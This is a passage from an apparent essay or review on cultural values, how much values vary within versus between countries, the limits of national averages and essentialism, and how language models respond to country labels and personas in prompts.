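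### Testing language models against human consensus

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the consensus approach to compare language models with survey respondents. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity, which they called "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and five with much more, which they called "multi-culture" (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). The labels concern ethnicity, and people in a "single-culture" country can still disagree, as Greeks do in their views about their parents. They asked ten models 146 questions from twelve domains of the World Values Survey, with prompts such as "How would someone from Greece answer the following question?" Six versions of the prompt gave 60 sets of model answers per country.

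They first pooled the models with the human respondents and estimated the competence of both together. People scored highest on happiness, migration, political participation, social trust and social norms, but some models beat the human average in other domains. A higher score means that the model's answers are closer to the majority's than an average Greek's are, not that the model knows Greece better than Greeks do. Getting close to the majority is easy for a system that guesses the typical answer.

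They then estimated one consensus for the people and another for the models, and compared them on two measures. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding to the survey's scale. The difference in variance is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models, minus the same share among people. A positive difference means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

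| Domain | Same consensus answer (single / multi) | Difference in variance (single / multi) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +0.176 / +0.167 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.121 / +0.228 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.305 / −0.031 |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% / 34% | −0.216 / −0.101 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.150 / +0.202 |
| Economic values | 32% / 28% | +0.082 / +0.139 |

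Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. In consensus inflation, which they found for religious values and corruption, the models' answers matched the human consensus but overstated its strength. In a consensus gap, found for happiness in single-culture countries, the models' answers mostly differed from people's and agreed with one another much less than people's did. In a heterogeneity gap, found for science and economic values, the models' answers agreed with one another but often differed from people's. Ethical values, which they don't assign to a pattern, look like a weaker case of the consensus gap.

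The happiness result has less to do with values than the name suggests, because the sample questions for this domain ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. People in Japan or the Netherlands probably give similar answers because few of them go hungry. The corruption questions similarly ask how many officials and business executives are corrupt. The result for religious values is therefore the best evidence here that models overstate agreement about values.

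Some of that overstatement comes from the set-up. Even a model that encoded the exact distribution of Greek answers could respond to "How would someone from Greece answer?" with the most common answer every time, since it can give only one. Ten such models would agree almost perfectly. The 60 sets of answers are also not independent, because each model produced six. Still, a developer who asks a model what Greeks think will often use a similar prompt and get the same exaggerated agreement.

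Both measures have weaknesses. Consensus consistency gives an answer close to the consensus no more credit than a distant one, which penalizes the ten-point science questions more than the four-point corruption questions. The difference in variance can make a divided population look united. In the country with two opposed camps, the first factor would explain all of the variance, and Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence drops the minus signs that would have revealed the split. Real populations rarely divide so neatly, so the error is probably smaller in the study's data.

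The table can make the country groups look more different than they were. After Pothugunta and Lalor corrected for testing twelve domains, the groups differed significantly only on happiness, and only in variance. The models tested include GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, none of which was near the frontier in 2026. But larger models generally agreed more strongly than smaller ones, so there is no reason to assume newer models are free of the problem.

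### Country scores

Many developers and researchers use a country's scores on a few value dimensions, which are much shorter than a table of answers. Hofstede built the best-known set from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. One of his dimensions runs from collectivism to individualism. Schwartz (2006), in *A theory of cultural value orientations*, started from theory instead. He proposed seven orientations that a culture might have, which form three dimensions, and then tested them on survey data. One dimension contrasts cultures that see people as embedded in a group with cultures that see them as autonomous.

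Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey itself. According to Vivid Maps' *Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map*, they reduced ten indicators to two dimensions and plotted countries on them. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" to "self-expression". The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second as measuring how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, which is close to the Greek daughter's problem. The *WVS Cultural Map* also asserts that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions.

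A country score leaves out the specific question, so it doesn't distinguish a duty to pay for a parent's care from a duty to provide it at home. It also leaves out the spread of answers. If "agree strongly" counts as 5 and "disagree strongly" as 1, the average Greek answer on the duty to care for an ill parent is about 3.6, although one Greek in six rejects the duty. A country where 59% agreed, 41% were neutral and nobody disagreed would have the same average, so an assistant with only the average couldn't tell the two countries apart.

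Hofstede's scores have drawn the most criticism. In 2002 Brendan McSweeney, an accounting scholar, called the work "a triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". He argued that the employees of one company can't represent a nation, that questionnaires are a poor way to identify a culture, and that Hofstede treated national culture as the only cause of how people in a country behave.

In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) replied that he had measured differences between countries, not whole national cultures. He argued that IBM staff may differ from their compatriots, but if they do so in the same way everywhere, comparing staff in two countries still shows how the countries differ. He had also found the main differences among 362 non-IBM managers from about 30 countries, and he counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside measures, such as income inequality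 and spending on foreign aid. He said that economic or political factors often explain behaviour better than culture does. He wrote that the dimensions were constructs, which researchers should drop if they stopped being useful.

The reply is fairly but not completely convincing about differences between countries. IBM staff may have been much less typical in a poor country than in a rich one, which would distort the comparison. The 400 correlations also include only the significant ones, and Hofstede conceded that different replications confirm different dimensions. McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016), in *Claiming too much, delivering too little*, later tested only one of his many generalisations, a favourite about industrial conflict, and found that it had no predictive power.

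Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support using the scores to describe a country's people, as a developer would be tempted to do. If IBM staff in Greece and the Netherlands were both more individualist than their compatriots, the gap between the countries could be accurate while both scores were wrong as descriptions. A developer might then correctly conclude that Greeks are more collectivist than the Dutch, but would not know how collectivist Greeks are, and would know even less about the daughter. McSweeney points out in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) that Hofstede himself calculated that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in people's answers.

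## How much members of a group differ, and what essentialism assumes

Hofstede's figure of 4.2% means that differences between country averages made up about 4% of the total variance in the IBM employees' answers, and differences among people from the same country made up the other 96%. Few people have any feel for a share of variance. This one makes nationality look nearly useless as a guide to what someone values, so it helps to work out what it means for two actual people.

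### Splitting the variance

Suppose four carers rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly a child is obliged to look after an ageing parent at home. Two from one village answer 3 and 7, and two from another answer 5 and 9. The village averages are 5 and 7, and the overall average is 6.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The four answers lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the overall average, so the total variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Each carer lies 2 points from her own village's average, so the variance within villages is 4. Each village average lies 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between villages is 1. The parts always add up in this way:

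total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Here a fifth of the variance lies between the villages and four-fifths lies between neighbours.

For larger populations, take two groups of equal size whose scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Let the standard deviation within each group, which is the square root of its variance, be 1, and let the two means lie d apart. Each mean is then d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is d²/4, and its share of the total is:

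share between groups = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4)

A share of 10% gives a d of 0.67, so the means are two-thirds of a within-group standard deviation apart. The two curves overlap over about 74% of their area. If a researcher picks one person at random from each group, the one from the higher group scores higher 68% of the time. A quarter of the higher group scores below the lower group's average.

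Knowing a person's group barely helps to predict their score. If we know nothing about the person, our best guess is the overall mean, and our typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.054. If we know their group and guess its mean, the error falls to 1, which is about 5% less.

| Variance between groups | Gap between means (d) | Overlap | Higher-group member scores higher | Cut in typical error |
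|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 89% | 58% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 82% | 63% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 74% | 68% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 76% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 32% | 92% | 29% |

The 68% chance and the 5% improvement describe the same two groups, but only the first sounds like useful knowledge. People can usually make a group difference look big or small by choosing which number to report.

The same arithmetic works for yes/no questions. Pew's figures on sons' responsibility for ageing parents are 60% in Karnataka and 25% in Kerala. If the two states were equal in size, about 13% of the variance in answers would lie between them. Treating Georgia and the Netherlands the same way, with 93% and 16% agreement on long-term care, 60% of the variance lies between the two countries. So a country label can be very informative for some questions and some pairs of countries.

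### How much values vary between countries

Other estimates of the share of differences in values that lies between countries are as low as Hofstede's or lower. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* reports that Gerhart and Fang recalculated his data in 2005 and found that nationality explains roughly 2 to 4% of the differences in individuals' values. It also cites a review of English-language research on individualism and collectivism, in which country explained 1.2%. *Personality traits across countries* gives a similarly low figure for how much nationality explains personality, an average of 1.8%.

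Some of the measured variance within countries is noise. The same person might answer "agree" one day and "neither" another, which adds to the measured differences between people. If half of the within-country variance in Hofstede's questions were noise, the share between countries would rise from 4.2% to about 8%. Most of the real variation would still be between people in the same country.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) looked for a pattern that held across different ways of measuring values. They used one questionnaire with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance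 to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships.

People might rate themselves against their neighbours, which would hide real differences between countries. A Greek daughter surrounded by very dutiful relatives might call herself only moderately dutiful, while a Dutch daughter with the same values might call herself very dutiful. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect, and for national habits in using rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

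They found that only conformity values looked like good candidates for the kind of shared meaning people usually have in mind when they speak of a culture. In Schwartz's scheme, these values include honouring parents and elders, so the care-home question may be one of the better cases for a group description.

People in different countries could still share abstract values but differ in what they think those values require. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people in different countries for examples of each value. In most cases, the examples varied more within countries than between them. Participants could also reliably match most examples from another country to the right value.

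The most quoted figure comes from Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*. They combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions or similar ones, and found that 16–21% of the variance lay between countries and 79–84% within them. They concluded that national averages are poor estimates of the values of individuals or small groups.

The conclusion is probably right, but the 79–84% reflects differences between samples from the same country, not between individuals. Each data point is the average of a whole sample, such as the managers in one study, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Samples from the same country might still differ in occupation, age or the year of the survey. Individual Greeks would differ from one another more than samples of Greeks do. This may be why studies of individuals find that a much smaller share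 of the variation is between countries.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 individuals in 60 countries. They compared every pair of countries on 22 measures, including ten values, moral attitudes and trust, and calculated how much the two distributions of answers overlapped. They did the same for religions, income groups, education levels, age groups, and men and women.

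| Groups compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Countries | 84% |
| Religious denominations | about 90% |
| Income groups | 96% |
| Education levels | 96% |
| Age groups | 96% |
| Women and men | 97% |

The average gap between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If the country averages themselves roughly follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to about 11% of the variance lying between countries, close to the 10% in the worked example. (With 60 countries, most pairs lie closer together than the two groups in that example, and a few lie much further apart.)

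At the extremes, the median answer on whether abortion, homosexuality and similar matters can be justified was 1.14 out of 10 in Pakistan and 7.14 in both the Netherlands and Sweden, and the overlap between countries fell as low as 6%. With that little overlap, differences between the two countries compared would account for more than three-quarters of the variance. On violence, including a man beating his wife, the answers of Rwandans and Swedes overlapped by only 28%.

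Low overlap doesn't always mean two countries disagree in practice. Indians and Libyans overlapped by only 42% on trust in science, but both groups scored well above the middle of the scale. Hanel and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between medians as a percentage of the whole scale. They counted two groups as more different than similar only if the overlap was under 50% and the gap was over 50%. Just 274 of 41,821 comparisons met this standard, all of them between countries. The standard is demanding, since medians of 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale would not meet it.

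Taras and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. In their data, seven occupational groups accounted for about half the variance in "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power. Hanel and colleagues, however, found that countries differed from one another more than income groups or education levels did.

For an assistant that advises ordinary people, the second result deserves more weight. It comes from individuals in broad national samples, whereas the people in the 558 studies were on average 28.9 years old with 14.1 years of education, and the dimensions were designed for work-related values. Someone's job may well predict how she feels about her boss's authority without predicting much about what she thinks she owes her father. However, the World Values Survey measures income relative to other people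 in the same country, so its top income group mixes rich people from poor countries with much richer people from rich ones. This could hide some of the effect of wealth.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is an error in reasoning from groups to individuals, which Taras and colleagues describe as "acting as if the average represents the instance". An assistant makes this error if it sees 60% agreement in Greece and treats the daughter as someone who agrees.

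The sociologist W. S. Robinson described a less obvious version in 1950. Using the 1930 US census, he found that immigrants were somewhat more likely than people born in the country to be illiterate, with a correlation of about +0.12 among individuals. Across states, however, the correlation was about −0.53. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was unusually literate. A reader who saw only the state figures might wrongly conclude that immigrants were the more literate group.

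So a relationship between two things can change direction when the unit changes from places to people. An invented example shows how this could mislead an assistant about care homes:

| | Share who are religious | Religious people who accept care homes | Other people who accept them | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Region B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 32% |

People in the more religious region accept care homes more, perhaps because the homes there are better. But within each region, religious people accept them less than secular people do. A developer with only the regional totals would wrongly conclude that a religious user is more open to a care home than a secular one.

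This problem affects many of the country scores that developers might use. For example, a correlation between national individualism and national wealth doesn't show that richer people within a country are more individualist. They may be, but testing that requires data on individuals.

Group averages are still useful. Taras and colleagues accept national averages for research about nations themselves, such as studies of GDP per capita. Small differences in averages can also have large effects on institutions. Suppose that, in the two groups with 10% of the variance between them, everyone who scores above the midpoint between the two means votes for a law requiring children to support their parents. The law would pass with 63% of the vote in one group and fail with 37% in the other, even though the two groups overlap by 74%.

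A daughter in the first group would live under that law whatever her own values were. She might also find fewer care homes nearby, because fewer of her neighbours would use one. The group average is a poor guide to her beliefs but a fairly good guide to her situation, which an assistant also needs to understand.

In the same two groups, 4.8% of the higher group and 1.0% of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above the midpoint. A difference that barely helps to predict a typical person's score thus makes very strong views almost five times as common in the higher group. This could matter to an organisation planning services for families who would never consider a care home. But over 95% of the higher group does not hold such a strong view. The ratio also depends heavily on the bell curve being accurate far from the centre, where real data often depart from it.

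### Four assumptions behind essentialism

An essentialist view of Greeks and their parents assumes that a sharp line separates Greeks from other people, that all Greeks hold much the same values, that these values change little over time, and that a Greek nature causes them. Evidence can support or undermine each assumption separately.

**Sharp boundaries.** Answers from different countries overlap by 84% on average, so values do not usually divide people sharply by country, although the overlap of 6% on sexual morality comes close to a sharp division. Borders are also often a poor guide to where one way of life ends and another begins. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. They also used a statistical procedure to sort samples by individualism without fixing the number of groups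 in advance. It produced only four groups, which followed wealth, with poorer people more collectivist and richer people more individualist.

In *Ethnicity without Groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker criticises "groupism", his term for the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as bounded, uniform things that have interests and act. He distinguishes a category, which is a way of sorting people, from a group, whose members recognise one another and act together. "Greek Orthodox" on a form is a category. Research is needed to find out whether the people who tick it behave as a group, and the answer can change, for instance when a conflict draws them together.

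Brubaker doesn't claim that ethnicity is unreal or unimportant. People may organise their lives around categories and fight over who belongs in them. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) describes an exchange that the anthropologist Norma Mendoza-Denton recorded between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One girl challenged the other in Spanish, and the second girl told her not to use Spanish because she didn't speak it well enough. Both treated Spanish as a sign of being truly Mexican and argued over which of them could claim it. A database that only labelled both girls "Latina" would not record this dispute.

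**Uniformity.** The variance figures are strong evidence against the idea that members of a nation share the same values. Even one person's values may not be consistent. In *Culture in Action* (1986), the sociologist Ann Swidler compared a culture to a tool kit of stories, symbols, habits and skills that people use to put together ways of acting. People know many more of these than they use at any one time, and some of them conflict.

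The Greek daughter may know the saying that a child never abandons a parent, stories about mothers who refused to be a burden, and the argument that nurses do the job better than tired relatives. She could use the saying to get her brother to help, and a month later make the argument about nurses to her aunts. On a survey question about whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, she would have to reduce all of this to one answer.

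A weakness of the tool-kit view is that it can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, because some tool will always fit. It becomes testable when it predicts something, such as that the same people will give different justifications to different audiences. It also allows for group differences, since two communities can have different tools available even if no member of either uses them all.

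The anthropologist Michael Fischer takes a similar view in *Cultural dynamics* (2008). He describes culture as capabilities and resources that people use to deal with problems, and proposes recording what is permitted or required instead of what people will do. In one of his examples, from weather forecasting in the Gilbert Islands, a crab that blocks its hole and scratches the sand flat is a sign of bad weather, when an islander is not permitted to make a long voyage. The rule permits a long voyage in fine weather but doesn't predict that he will make one. A similar rule for Greek families might state when a care home is acceptable without predicting who would choose one.

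A group's values can change, which should not happen if they come from a fixed nature. God became less important to Greeks within a decade, for example. Taras and colleagues found that power distance and the dislike of uncertainty have been falling worldwide, while individualism has been steadier.

The differences between countries' values also change over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* covers the 76 countries that have taken part in more than one round of the World Values Survey. It puts the 40 value questions common to every round on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures how widely the country averages spread in each round. The averages have moved further apart, which counts against the essentialist argument that all countries are changing together while the differences between them remain. It also counts against the expectation that modern life will make all countries alike, and it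 means that a table of national differences from the 1970s may be out of date.

Essentialism assumes that a group's nature causes its members' values, and this is its hardest assumption to test. Fischer cites the anthropologist George Murdock, who argued in 1971 that culture and social structure are descriptions of patterns in how individuals interact, and so can't be the source of those patterns. If "Greek culture" is partly a name for the fact that Greek daughters look after their parents, then citing Greek culture doesn't explain why they do.

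Taras and colleagues think that differences in values between places come mostly from people's circumstances. They think people in a Chinese village are more collectivist than people in lower Manhattan because the two places differ in wealth, politics and social make-up, not because they are on different continents. When they analyzed such factors alongside country, country was a statistically significant predictor of only two of the four dimensions, and only a weak one. They acknowledge that their analysis can establish only associations.

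Hanel and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They argue that if countries differed mainly because some have more educated, older or more religious people, then groups defined by education, age or religion should differ more than countries do. These groups actually differ less, so something about living in a particular country probably matters beyond the mix of people in it. It could be the country's laws, schools, pensions or history. None of these explanations requires people in a country to share a fixed nature, and a daughter's views on caring for her parents could change if the government built good care homes in her town.

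### Thick description

The critics so far mostly argue about how to count people. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz worried instead that an accurate record of behaviour can leave out what the behaviour means. In a 1973 essay, he borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which one boy's eyelid twitches and another boy winks at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but only the second boy sent a message. A third boy might make the same movement to mock the second boy's clumsy wink. A "thin" description reports the movement, while a "thick" description explains what the boy was doing, which requires knowing the codes he and his friends share.

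Moving a father into a care home can also mean several things. One daughter does it because she is tired of him. Another spends her savings on the best home in the city, and a third is keeping a promise that he would never have to be washed by his own child. Their relatives might call the first an abandonment and the other two acts of love. All three women would appear in the same row of a table on the use of residential care.

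An assistant can learn from a thick description what to listen for, which it can't learn from percentages. But readers can't easily check a thick description. Another anthropologist might interpret the same family differently, and a single well-described family doesn't establish how common its situation is. If the daughter says that her aunts will be ashamed of her, a thick description helps an assistant understand what kind of shame this might be, and a survey helps it judge whether most of her neighbours would agree with the aunts.

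Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply Geertz's idea to language models. They object that developers usually represent culture through categories such as nationality and lists of facts, then count a model as aligned if its answers resemble a benchmark. They want "thick outputs", answers that reflect layers of meaning such as respect, hierarchy and family relationships. This requires a model to have adequate information about a limited cultural context, be able to produce such answers, and tie them to what the user has said or implied.

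Tying the answer to the user's own words is essential, because thickness alone could make stereotyping worse. A long, sensitive answer about shame and sacrifice in Greek families would be more persuasive than a bare rule, and just as wrong for a daughter who feels neither. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment makes sense only for particular interactions, not as a general property of a model. This is sensible, but they have not tested it.

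*Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter version of the argument by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, suggests practical steps such as interviews, focus groups and raters who can recognise a culturally well-grounded answer. It also recommends choosing limited contexts, such as "Vietnamese family dynamics". That is narrower than "Vietnamese culture" but still covers tens of millions of families, which differ from one another. Dividing people more finely doesn't remove the problem of variation within groups because, as Taras and colleagues point out, smaller groups are more uniform but also harder to tell apart.

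Zhou and colleagues go further and question whether the facts in many cultural datasets are about the right people. Some developers search social media for statements of the form "in this group, people believe this". Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can yield only stereotypes. They start from how words become signs of a group. Someone who says "pop" for a fizzy drink may reveal that she comes from the American Midwest. Once other people notice, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes common knowledge, and it can remain so even after Midwesterners stop saying it.

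In Pittsburgh, the picture of an authentic local as unpretentious and mad about sport grew out of the city's immigrant working class, and it has survived even though many residents now work in health care or higher education. Similarly, a comment that "Greeks would never put their parents in a home" is evidence of what the commenter thinks about Greeks. Comments also leave out whatever members find too obvious to mention.

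The claim is less drastic than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues use the linguist William Labov's definition of a stereotype as a feature that people explicitly talk about. A stereotype in this sense may be true, and group members may repeat it themselves. The argument applies best to collections of online comments, such as CultureBank, and is much weaker against surveys that ask people about their own values.

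Zhou and colleagues also read the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 36% used nationality to mark cultural boundaries, and 28% admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. Researchers evidently know about the problem but keep using the categories for convenience.

Zhou and colleagues suggest localization instead, which means adapting one application to a stated audience, as software companies do when they translate a website. They suggest that a health chatbot might do better to group users by how well they understand medical language than by nationality. For an assistant that advises on care homes, the useful distinction might be whether the user has siblings nearby or can afford a good home. It is easier to ask users about such facts than about their culture, and they are less likely to resent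 the question.

### Averages without an essence

Someone who works with group averages could accept nearly all of this criticism and continue their work. Logically, they can report that 60% of a Greek sample agreed with the duty to care for an ill parent without assuming a sharp group boundary, uniform values, permanence or a Greek nature. Hofstede made a similar argument when he defended his dimensions as constructs.

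The reply is less convincing for an average on its own. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that averages hide incompatible values within a culture, and propose describing a culture by how often each set of priorities occurs. Suppose half of a population puts security first and freedom last, and the other half does the reverse. On average, the population gives both values middling importance, but no individual does, so an assistant that tailored its advice to the average would suit nobody.

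People who use averages also tend to forget the variation that averages leave out. Taras and colleagues quote studies that measured managers' "cultural background" by their passports, or classified participants as high or low in acceptance of unequal power based on their country of origin. Many comparisons of countries don't report standard deviations, so readers can't work out how much the countries' distributions overlap. Taras and colleagues add that researchers have learned to include a paragraph on the limits of national scores and then use the scores anyway.

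Hanel and colleagues tested how readers interpret such comparisons. They showed 291 people graphs of two groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. When the true overlap was 80%, people who saw two overlapping bell curves answered 78 on average, while people who saw a standard bar chart of the two averages answered 65. A description of averages can therefore lead readers to overestimate how much two groups differ, even when every number in it is correct.

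The type of graph affected people's answers, since the gap was the same in each. The answers don't quite test accuracy, though, because "how similar" could mean something other than the percentage of overlap. Surprisingly, people who saw overlapping histograms gave the lowest average answer, 57, even though histograms also show the whole distribution. Adding the spread to a description doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it, and how it is shown matters a great deal.

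The same may be true of language models. A developer who replaces "Greeks believe in caring for their parents" with the full table of answers removes the essentialist assumption from the prompt. But the model could reintroduce it by giving every Greek user the most common answer, especially since models' answers often vary less than people's.

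## Giving a language model a group label or persona

The easiest way to adapt an assistant to a group is to name the group in the prompt. A developer can write "The user is Greek Orthodox," or tell the model to answer as a Greek Orthodox woman of fifty, which makes the label a persona. Neither instruction specifies any values, so the model has to supply them.

### How a label changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The words "Greek Orthodox" are part of that text, so they change the numbers and therefore the probabilities. If the training text often mentions shame near Greek families, the model becomes more likely to write "shame" in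 its advice, and the rest of the sentence then tends to build on that word. The model's version of "Greek values" comes from a huge number of passages by people who may or may not be Greek, and nobody has checked it.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state of three open models just before they answered, with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the internal state least in all three, so a model given no country already behaves roughly as if the prompt had named the United States. The more a country's name changed the internal state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across 75 countries.

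The same study compared a bare label with a written statement. It used 9,261 everyday situations, which an AI model wrote from the country profiles in the Cultural Atlas, a reference site on customs. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, people there don't open gifts straight away. The models being tested gave open-ended advice, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented norm.

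| What the prompt contained besides the situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| The country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| The norm | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| The country and the norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| The country and the opposite of the norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The label helps, but between a quarter and two-fifths of the answers still conflict with the norm. Stating the norm works much better. Stating only a value, such as the importance of not offending others, works about as well as naming the country, probably because a value indicates what matters without specifying what to do.

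All three models did worse with a false norm than with no information at all. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false norm while answering, the share of matching answers returned to about the level seen when the models were given only the country, so the false norm hadn't erased what they had learned about it. A written statement therefore has a different weakness from a label. A person can check it, but the model will mostly use it without checking, and in practice it may come from a careless user or an outdated web page.

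The Atlas gives one description per country, so these percentages don't measure whether the advice would suit a particular Indonesian host. The models did better when they only had to choose between two options (76% to 87% with the country named). Most of the studies below use multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how well models adapt when giving advice.

### From simulated voters to named countries

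Labels became popular as a cheap substitute for survey respondents. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic descriptions of people and reproduced the spread of answers in an American election survey, a method they called "silicon sampling". The same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions models reflect and found that left-leaning, educated and wealthy people were disproportionately represented, although two of the models that usually sounded liberal gave notably conservative answers about religion.

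In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put ten survey questions to five GPT models and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person from a named country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that this improved the results for some countries but failed, or even increased bias, for others.

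### What models lean towards by default

The Western lean also appears in newer work. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its "self-expression" half.

The claim that models lean Western is fairly safe, but a model's exact position is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries lie from one another, but barely moved Qwen2.5-3B. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from wording and chance was larger than the spread between models. That makes it hard to tell one model from another, or to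 say that a particular model has Swedish values, but it doesn't undermine a lean that nearly all of them share.

Whether a model takes after its developer's country is less clear. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a version of Hofstede's questionnaire. With no country in the prompt, five of the eight came out closest to the United States, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were also among the five, and they lay further from China than any other model did. (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 came out closest to Iran, which should lower our confidence in the measure.)

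Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and found that each pair followed the pattern of its home country. But for this comparison they kept only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which shows the direction of the differences but exaggerates their size. The two studies may both be right, because a Chinese model's answers could favor hierarchy more than an American model's and still be closer to American scores than to Chinese ones.

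A model's default leanings matter most when someone asks it for advice. Jeripity Venkata, who found the individualist lean in models' advice, gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored the answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). The advice differed from local survey answers by 0.76 points on average and by as much as 1.85 points, for Nigeria. Naming the user's country in the prompt ("I am from India") made the advice more collectivist, but usually not enough to match the local answers.

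Japan was the exception, because the models' advice was more collectivist than expected from the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes, which is plausible. However, part of the result may come from how individualism was scored. Low religiosity and acceptance of divorce count as individualism in the survey score, and by that standard Japan is more individualist than the United States.

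### Four ways to mention a country

A developer can mention a country in a prompt in several ways that sound interchangeable. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared them on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the distance between each model's answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with the plain English question. The distances for the plain English question were between 0.31 and 0.37.

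| Model | Local language, no country | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language changed many answers, but three of the four models came no closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, and it reduced the gap between the model's answers and people's answers by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

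That is less bad than it sounds, because each model gave a single answer, and no single answer can match a divided population. On the question about caring for an ill parent, even the best single answer ("agree") would be about 0.19 away from the distribution of Greek answers.

The gains were largest where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. They were large for Jordan, Egypt and India, and largest for questions about God. Results were poor for questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and missed the high level of trust in China. A label seems to make the model retrieve a rough picture of a country, which is useful for features that are widely written about.

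It's also unclear whether "I am from Greece" should change an answer much. The daughter who writes it may only want the assistant to discuss care homes in Greece. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model should adapt in that case.

The language of the conversation can also affect advice, but not in a consistent direction. Jeripity Venkata compared advice given in English with advice given in the user's own language, naming the country in both cases. In the user's own language, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist, Gemini's was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. All of these shifts were under 0.15 points on the five-point scale, and the two AI judges who scored the advice agreed only moderately, so I would not base a product on them.

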